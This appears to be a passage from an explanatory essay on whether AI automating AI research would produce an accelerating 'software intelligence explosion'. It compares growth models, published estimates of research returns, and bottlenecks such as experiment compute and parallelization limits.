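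That is the pattern one would expect if running the same model more times soon stops helping, while a better model can solve problems the older one can't. But Tao's account doesn't hold the budget fixed. Newer models often use more computing power on each attempt, and more people try them, so an older model with the same resources might also have solved some of the same problems.

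## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

In the experiments with teams of agents, people decided how many agents to run. If agents did all AI research, their number would depend on their discoveries, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more agents. Progress would then keep accelerating if each doubling of research effort more than doubled software efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and most of those for AI are a little above it.

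Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model. A set of chips can run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing down.

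Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write four and a half in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both versions, but they differ in whether the number of papers needed for the next doubling rises faster or more slowly than the number of researchers.

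### The condition in the standard model

The law of motion gives the same result. Under full automation, research effort R equals C · A, where C is the fixed stock of chips that run the AI researchers and A is the efficiency of the software. Putting this into the growth-rate form of the law gives:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. (Toby Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. That number is also above 1 when progress accelerates, but otherwise it has a different value.)

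An r of exactly 1 would give steady exponential growth. Hitting that value by chance would be odd, although Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep r near 1 by adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Here is what that means for several values:

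| r | λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings, in first doubling times | Growth rate after a millionfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 76% | 4 | 250 times the original |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 93% | 15 | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 97% | 29 | 2 times |
| 1 | any | 100% | no limit | unchanged |
| 0.83 | 0.6 | 109% | no limit | about a fifth |

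The second and third rows have the same r, but acceleration takes about twice as long in the third. The exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), so for a given r, the parallel exponent λ determines how quickly progress accelerates but doesn't affect whether it does.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, software efficiency first doubles in one month, r is 0.7, and no work is duplicated. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first year.

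### Why the series has to stop

Eth and Davidson expect a physical limit to what software can achieve on fixed hardware. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero, so any explosion eventually ends. They see no reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all of AI research, since humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

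The distance to the limit matters a great deal if r is only slightly above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, a gain of six orders of magnitude makes progress only four times as fast as at the start. That gain is about twenty doublings, which together take about 11 times as long as the first one, compared with 20 times at a constant pace. After 16 orders of magnitude, progress would be 40 times as fast. These figures are on the high side because they keep r at 1.2 all the way to the limit.

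The infinite series also depends on growth following a power law. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), growth is faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord also shows that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

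Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build. The first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in the first year and almost 70 billion-fold in two years, but it remains finite at every date. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the mathematical singularity but still allows extremely fast progress.

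### How to estimate r

We can estimate r before research is fully automated, because human research on software follows the same law. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, if staff doubled every year, and 1 if staff tripled. This simple calculation counts only people as research effort.

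The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied for Epoch AI in 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains, and the researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

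For four other kinds of software, they had only one average growth rate each, and measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used a similar method but counted papers instead of people, and added an estimate for language models. The table also includes two judgements about AI software as a whole.

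| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| | Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | Authors | 1.1 |
| | Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 |
| | Solving logical formulas | Authors | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 |
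| | Language models | Papers | 1.89 |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and computer science degrees | about 4 |
| | AI software as a whole | Judgement from several fields | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | Judgement | 1.2 |

For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy imply an r of about 0.32. Software clearly has high returns to research, but most of the software estimates are very uncertain. The image recognition estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either keep speeding up or not.

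In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat Ho and Whitfill's estimates as preliminary evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent such an explosion, but they warn that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The derivation depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run, but the image recognition estimate measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a program needs. Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of about 8 months for the training efficiency of language models, and 3.6 months for the amount of text a dollar buys from a model of constant quality. For the same research effort, the second figure gives an r 2.2 times as high. But some of the fall in price comes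 from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so 2.2 overstates the difference in software.

Eth and Davidson reach their range of 1 to 4 by adjusting the measured values upwards. They think r could be up to twice as high when it includes gains beyond better training algorithms, such as better post-training and faster ways to run a model. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. They then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, and each new scale may have given researchers easy gains that weren't available before. Each of these adjustments is as large as the difference between most of the estimates and 1, and none was measured.

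According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more in larger training runs, and most of the rest may come from better data. If so, part of the apparent return to research came from growth in hardware, which allowed the same few inventions to be used at a larger scale. That part would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

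Whether r falls above or below the threshold also depends on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after late 2022 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled each year. With staff as the only input, r is about 1.3. When computing is included with the weight they give it, two thirds, which is roughly its share of research spending, their figures work out to an r of about 0.96.

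OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. Academic research probably grows more slowly, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. But fixed experiment compute could push every estimate of r below 1 unless AI labour can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether it can.

The data constrain λ even less. Ho and Whitfill mention that earlier work put λ, the exponent on research effort, above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. They regard this as unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. But as the table of doubling times shows, the ratio doesn't determine how quickly an explosion would develop.

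Another problem is that AI copies may have a different λ from the people in the data, which would change r. Suppose λ is 0.6 for people and r is 1.26, so β is about 0.48. If copies duplicate each other's work more and have a λ of 0.45, r falls to about 0.95 and progress no longer accelerates. If copies have a λ of 0.75, because their average ability doesn't fall as their number grows, r rises to almost 1.6. So λ affects only the pace of progress if r is already known for the researchers who will do the work.

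### Turning better AIs into more copies

The derivation assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not more capable, which is why Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion". To include more capable AIs, modellers have to convert greater ability into an equivalent number of copies. Eth and Davidson do this by definition, counting a new capability as a doubling of the software if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would.

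In practice, converting ability into an equivalent number of researchers starts with small differences between people. Suppose progress would be 1.5 times as fast if every researcher were one standard deviation more able, and also if there were three times as many researchers. One standard deviation of ability is then equivalent to tripling the number of researchers. If the same rate holds for every further standard deviation, six are equivalent to 729 times as many researchers (3⁶) and make progress about 11 times as fast (1.5⁶).

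The modeller converts a gain in ability into a number of copies, then uses λ to convert the copies back into a gain in pace. The second step only reverses the first, so the method doesn't require 729 average researchers to match one genius. For the same reason, λ can be held constant here, though that would be a poor assumption for hundreds of actual copies. The important assumption is that each further standard deviation of ability speeds up research by the same percentage, even far above the human range. Chess programs give some support for steady gains of that kind, but nobody has measured them for research.

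The exchange rate can decide whether the model predicts an explosion. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold gain in effective training compute provides 3.75 times as much labour through copies and speed. If A measures training efficiency, research effort then grows only as A^0.57, and progress accelerates only if the estimated r is above 1.74. If the model also includes the gain of 1.2 standard deviations in ability, and treats each standard deviation as equivalent to tripling the number of copies, a tenfold gain provides about 14 times as much labour, and an r of 0.87 is enough. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.26 for computer vision lies between those thresholds.

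Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on this exchange rate. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, so ability may matter far more than numbers, which would raise r. But if A measured intelligence directly, it would probably have grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

Ord argues that the model that leaves out ability is something of a lower bound, because developers can always make AIs smarter instead of more numerous when that helps more. This argument is reasonable if efficiency gains alone can sustain the process, but it doesn't help if they can't. Tadepalli avoids the conversion by setting separate conditions for capability and efficiency.

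### Do diminishing returns defeat the singularity hypothesis?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper defines "quickly" as within years or months at most. Thorstad argues that the claim needs very strong assumptions about growth, which its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't supported.

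One reason to doubt that self-improving AI will keep speeding up is that good ideas get harder to find, as they did in chip-making. If AI research is similar, each further improvement will take more effort than the last, and the process might slow down.

Diminishing returns stop the speed-up only if difficulty rises faster than the supply of research effort, and the chip example doesn't meet that condition. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold, which makes r about 5. If those researchers had been programs running on the chips, and each doubling of transistors had doubled their number, there would have been far more of them than the work required. In the US economy as a whole, difficulty does rise faster than the supply of research effort. For AI software, estimates of r are too close to 1 to tell.

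Anyone can overcome diminishing returns on paper by assuming faster growth, so Thorstad doesn't claim that they settle the matter on their own. He argues that people who assume faster growth should provide evidence for it. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, tries to do so. It argues that the empirical record makes strong growth plausible in machine learning, uses a mathematical model to work out when such growth would occur, and concludes that the singularity hypothesis still deserves serious attention.

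That is a fair conclusion from estimates of r that mostly lie between 0.8 and 2, but those estimates support little more than "plausible". The reply is also stronger about research labour than about intelligence. An r above 1 means that the same chips supply more and more research. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become vastly more intelligent, and how much intelligence the extra research would produce depends on returns to ability, which none of these estimates measure. A chess program made a million times more efficient would win nearly every game against the original, but it is hard to say whether it would be orders of magnitude more intelligent.

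## What changes when ability and numbers are counted separately?

Two recent models separate the ability of AI systems that do research from the number of those systems. Tadepalli's model distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them. The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters published in December 2025, treats research taste as a separate multiplier on everything else. With central estimates for the inputs, progress barely keeps accelerating in Tadepalli's model, and better taste alone is not quite enough to sustain acceleration in the AI Futures Model. Small changes in the inputs would reverse either result.

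### Dividing research into tasks

To avoid treating enough freshmen as the equal of Alec Radford, Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that an AI either can or can't do each of them. Research effort R then depends on four things:

- f is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- X is AI labour, measured in human researchers. It equals the computing power that runs the AIs multiplied by their efficiency, or output per unit of computing power on the tasks they can do.
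- L is the number of human researchers, which stays fixed.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is below 1, so extra work on one task can't fully make up for neglecting another.

If the developer assigns people and AIs to tasks in the best way, research effort is:

R = [f^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R also can't exceed L + X, the total number of workers. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to R = 1 / (f²/X + (1−f)²/L). For a laboratory with 100 human researchers, it gives:

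| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 AI researchers | 10,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 | 9,251 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 92,600 | 1 million |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds only 10% to research effort, because the 100 people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of an activity comes to limit the whole.

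In the first column, raising AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to research effort, because the same 1,000 AIs have to cover more tasks and so do less of each. Research effort becomes very large only when AI can do nearly all the tasks and there is also a lot of AI labour.

### The two conditions for acceleration

Better software increases both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology, A, shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% and raises efficiency by η%.

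AI labour then grows as A^η. The other limit is the last column of the table, the research effort that would be possible with unlimited AI labour. It equals L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ)), so it grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. Putting that rate into the law of motion shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are true:

- Efficiency returns: λη / β > 1
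- Capability returns: λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The first is r from the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The second is the number of times the human limit doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli therefore keeps the old condition and adds another, which makes an explosion harder to achieve.

The model makes an explosion easier in one respect, because full automation isn't necessary. AI's share of the tasks never quite reaches 100%, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

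### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Estimating capability returns requires knowing how fast AI's share of research tasks is growing, and nobody has published a list of those tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals.

Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR pays skilled professionals to do software and research tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

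A longer horizon alone doesn't show how much research AI can do, so Tadepalli makes three assumptions. The first is that the time a human expert needs for a task measures its difficulty. The second is that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The third is that, for T above four, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k).

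Fitting that curve to METR's tasks gives k = 1.31, which means each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before.

A doubling every 131 days means the horizon grows about 6.9-fold a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, to better software and the rest to more training compute. With fixed hardware, the horizon would therefore grow about 2.4-fold a year. That would cut the human-only share of the work each year to less than a third of its previous value. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, this would raise the human limit on research effort about 20-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so capability returns are ln 20 / ln 2.4, or 3.45 using unrounded figures.

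The value of k depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none has a measured length above 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon takes over only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns would then be about 1.4, which is still enough.

A bigger problem is using time to measure difficulty. METR's tasks are clearly scoped, scored automatically, and require little outside context. In real research, deciding which experiment to run next might take only an hour and still be beyond most researchers. An AI that can do a month of well-specified programming may not be able to make that decision as well as Radford would. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the kind of ability that motivated the model.

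### Efficiency is the closer call

Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The estimate closest to the quantity used in the model measures the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on the GPQA Diamond science test. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At the other extreme, in a study of language models, improvements that help equally at every scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

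Tadepalli averages these with two other estimates, giving half the weight to the first, and gets growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Since staff grew almost as fast, efficiency returns are 1.07. The first estimate alone would give 1.36, and the study of language models alone would give 0.1.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates:

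| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli says 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy and too old to support a precise forecast. A more robust result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

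But this result depends on where the model puts improvements in quality. Tadepalli concedes that quality and quantity remain interchangeable within each task, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. If choosing experiments is one of the tasks, the model still treats enough mediocre choosers as equal to one excellent chooser, and the problem with the freshmen arises again within that task. Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is reasonable for writing routine code, but less so for judging research ideas.

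Similarly, an AI with better research taste than any human counts only as more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

### Research taste as a multiplier

Superhuman taste is central to the AI Futures Model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, the model first predicts when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best human researchers' taste, and finally how fast it will improve after that. Its research effort is a product:

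research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is roughly how much experimental work the project gets done. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The model gives each diminishing returns by raising coding labour to a power of about 0.5 (the parallel exponent) and experiment compute to the power 0.65. It then combines the two with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so a severe shortage of either limits throughput.

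Neither exponent applies to taste. If everyone at a company gets twice as much out of each experiment, research goes twice as fast, whereas doubling the number of coders makes it at most 1.41 times as fast. Treating taste separately avoids the oddity, noted at the start, of applying the parallel exponent to ability.

The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, makes 3.7 times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies progress per experiment by about 1.5.

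With a parallel exponent of 0.5, a company that wanted the same gain from numbers alone would need 3.7², or about 14 times the staff. Even that would be enough only if the extra staff never had to wait for computing power. In the model, a company with median taste also needs more experiment compute:

| Taste, in standard deviations above the median | Progress per experiment | Coding labour needed to match it | Experiment compute also needed |
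|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 160 | 49 |
| 9 | 45 | 2,000 | 340 |

The forecasters' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. If the speedup is only 2 times, no number of coders could make up for a 3.7-fold difference in taste.

The figure of 3.7 looks plausible when compared with data on scientists' careers. In the physics study by Sinatra and colleagues, the personal factor Q, which captures lasting differences in citations per paper, rises by a factor of about 1.6 per standard deviation. That would put a physicist at the 99.9th percentile at about 4 times the median. The two figures are similar, although citations aren't the same as progress per experiment and both figures may include advantages other than ability.

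The model still doesn't represent reach, the hardest idea a mind can manage. Taste multiplies throughput, so a company whose researchers have poor taste can match the progress of one whose researchers have excellent taste if it has enough coders and chips. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow quantity to substitute for ability in this way on tasks AI can't do at all.

### The taste-only singularity

Once AI does all the research, better software produces AIs with better taste, which improve the software faster. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity" if the loop makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last without more coding labour or computing power. They focus on taste because they expect the computing power available for experiments to limit what further gains in coding can achieve.

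The loop accelerates if m, the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective training compute, is larger than the difficulty exponent β. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives central values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β.

With these values, research effort doesn't grow fast enough to keep software improving at the same rate. Software has to become about 16 times as efficient before taste doubles, since 1/0.248 is about four doublings. By then, improving at the same percentage rate takes 2.4 times as much research effort (16^0.315), but the company has only twice as much, so the next doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

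Because the inputs are so uncertain, 38% of simulations still showed accelerating progress. The simulations also include growth in computing power, so AI can improve a great deal even when taste alone doesn't sustain acceleration.

The rate at which taste improves is the hardest part to estimate. The forecasters assumed that AI would move through the human range of taste about as quickly as it had on various other measures. They also assumed that each further standard deviation of taste adds the same percentage to progress. A survey of 12 people roughly supported this second assumption within the human range, but the forecasters warn against relying on it. They also say that many of the other inputs are intuitive guesses.

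Their guesses have since become more favourable to an explosion. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised the multiplier for top researchers from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI research taste improves by about 10%, because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, use rates of improvement about 30% and 17% higher than Lifland's new one.

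These differences are large enough to change whether successive doublings get slower or faster. If everything else, including β, stays the same, Lifland's new values imply that each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. With Kokotajlo's values for taste, each would take about 11% less time than the last. The same update also made very fast progress less likely in the model, by including the time developers need to train a new AI before they can benefit from better algorithms.

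### How much better than human can taste get?

In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut objects to treating taste as a general ability. Sourbut thinks of it as a feel for which experiments will be informative, which researchers develop from the results of earlier ones. This feel becomes less reliable as research moves on to larger models and new kinds of data. An AI could get a one-time head start by reading every textbook, but after that its taste could improve only as fast as new experiments produced informative results.

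For this reason, Sourbut suspects there may be little room to improve on the best human teams. If the highest possible taste is twice that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, taste can double only once after AI matches that researcher, so the feedback loop ends soon after it starts.

All copies of an AI could learn from every experiment a company runs, while a human researcher follows only a few closely. AIs might also learn more from each result. These are reasons to expect AIs' research taste to exceed the human level, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

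The available evidence is about matching humans, not surpassing them. Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks where the right choice can be verified. It may be harder to match experts at choosing a research programme whose value becomes clear only years later.

In the same comments as Sourbut, Thomas Kwa of METR says he has no idea whether a mind 9 standard deviations above the human median would find ideas roughly 45 times as good, as the model implies.

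Kwa also questions how the model measures a company's taste. The model averages the taste of all the company's researchers, with AIs replacing the people they surpass. With the model's original numbers, the human average is about 1.1 times the median, so an AI at the 99.9th percentile that replaced everyone would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4.

But the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. If a person at the 99.9th percentile already chooses the important experiments, an AI with equal taste would improve those choices very little. Large gains would begin only once the AI's taste was better than that person's. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time.

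### Large gains without superhuman taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa tries to use only eight. He particularly objects to the original model's dependence on time horizons. One parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

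Tadepalli needs only the growth rate of time horizons, but the AI Futures Model also requires an estimate of how long a horizon AI must reach before it can replace all human coders. Kokotajlo first estimated three years. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. A 130-year task is hard to define, so their disagreement may be as much about the measure as about AI. In August the forecasters added two other ways to predict the automation of coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They now give the most weight to the first.

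Kwa's model uses neither time horizons nor a separate multiplier for taste:

dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^λ · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, and ζ is the exponent on computing power. L is human labour, and f is the share of research that AI has automated, which never reaches 100%. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI automates 99%, they get through research as if there were a hundred times as many of them.

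Even so, the median prediction is that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa concludes that AI could become extremely powerful without superhuman taste, although he accepts that such taste could make later progress faster than the model predicts. He wrote up the model in about 15 hours, and its inputs are also educated guesses.

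Most of that growth comes from more computing power rather than more AI labour. In the middle of METR's ranges, λ is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. At those values, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 2.6 times as fast, while the same increase in computing power makes it about 24 times as fast.

Kwa's inputs give a value of at most about 0.78 for Tadepalli's capability returns. With fixed hardware and a fixed human staff, progress would slow down in every simulation. The model therefore doesn't support a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed.

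Tadepalli estimates the same quantity at 3.45. The estimates differ partly because Kwa allows no substitution between tasks, so the remaining human work holds back research more. Kwa also gives labour a small exponent because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, while Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute.

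## What could hold back a very large workforce of AI researchers?

The most serious limit is probably computing power for experiments, because adding AI researchers doesn't add any. The researchers might also have to wait for steps that can't be sped up, hinder each other's work, or spend months training each new generation of AI. These limits would remain even if AI did every research task, so they are in addition to the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's model. All of them would slow research, but it isn't clear that any would prevent an explosion.

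### Steps that nobody can hurry

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and for 10 of those days everyone is waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and at a hundred times as fast it takes 10.9 days. The waiting still takes 10 days however fast AI does the rest, so the project can't be sped up more than tenfold.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967, and it is now called Amdahl's law:

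speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

- s is the share of the original time that goes on work nobody can divide or hurry.
- k is how many times as fast the rest of the work becomes.

As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s. Once the other work is a hundred times as fast, making it ten times faster again saves less than a day, while halving the waiting time saves five days.

Researchers could reduce the waiting by planning their experiments better. Suppose the 10 days consist of five two-day runs, and the team plans each run using the result of the last. If better planning cut the number of runs to two, they would wait only 4 days, and the maximum speed-up would rise to 25-fold.

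They could also run more experiments side by side. A team that has to make three choices, with four options for each, can settle them one at a time in three rounds, using 12 runs. Testing every combination at once takes only one round but 64 runs. With ten such choices, the first method takes 40 runs and the second more than a million. Trammell's extreme example is trying every possible setting of a model with 10 trillion parameters. With today's technology, the storage alone would be far too big for light to have crossed it since the Big Bang.

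Money can speed up some slow steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that moves its budget to whatever AI can't do. If that work takes up 10% of both the time and the budget, and AI makes everything else instant and free, the laboratory can spend ten times as much on the remaining work. If the extra spending makes that work ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This applies to work that more staff or instruments can speed up, but not to a training run that already uses as many chips as it can.

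Jones's calculation corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between research tasks, which is about the median across the hundreds of fields in a 2019 study he co-wrote. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't sped up nearly as much, so other steps must be holding it back.

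A fixed s rules out endless acceleration, but Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would still mean a decade of progress every year.

### How many researchers can work at once?

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can always make twice as many robots by building a second, identical factory. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that research is different, because a second team that repeats the first team's work discovers almost nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different things at the same time and then combine the results.

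The law of motion accounts for some wasted effort through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

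This gives three cases for an intelligence explosion. The last two columns give rough numbers for them, calculated from the law of motion with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, assuming that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens | Growth in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
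|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of researchers | The usual explosion | 2 times or more | 93% |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole | A slower explosion | 1.87 times | 97% |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Faster growth, but no lasting acceleration | 1.78 times | 100% |

With these numbers, progress slows down if the limit rises less than 1.78-fold per doubling.

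The limit on how many AI researchers a company can usefully employ may also take a while to matter. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers and could use 10,000. Its workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, but the number it can use grows only with the square root of efficiency. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, both numbers reach 100,000. Until then, progress speeds up just as it would without a limit. After that it slows down, so early acceleration would be poor evidence that an explosion will last.

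We can't learn much about this limit from past data either. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than of ways to use them, has usually held back progress. If he is right, estimates of r come from conditions in which the limit hardly mattered. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in his model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Trammell gives several reasons why AIs may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They presumably won't leave to start a rival company. For now, copies of a model think too much alike, which he considers a severe limitation. In his example, quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. But developers can change an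 AI far more easily than a person's brain, so they might eventually build teams more varied than human ones.

Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. A workforce that keeps growing fast enough could still reach the new limit. But the limit applies only to the number of researchers, so AIs could still speed up research by becoming more able.

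Trammell's proposed test, with larger and larger groups of agents, would help measure the limit. Since every group would start from the same point and have the same amount of time, researchers could separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of rising difficulty. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far the limit moves. The Kaggle experiment in which four agents did about as well as eight is a small version of the group-size test, and its comparison of agents with and without shared results is a start on testing coordination tools. But the three cases depend on how fast the limit rises as AI improves, and measuring that would require repeating the tests with successive generations of models.

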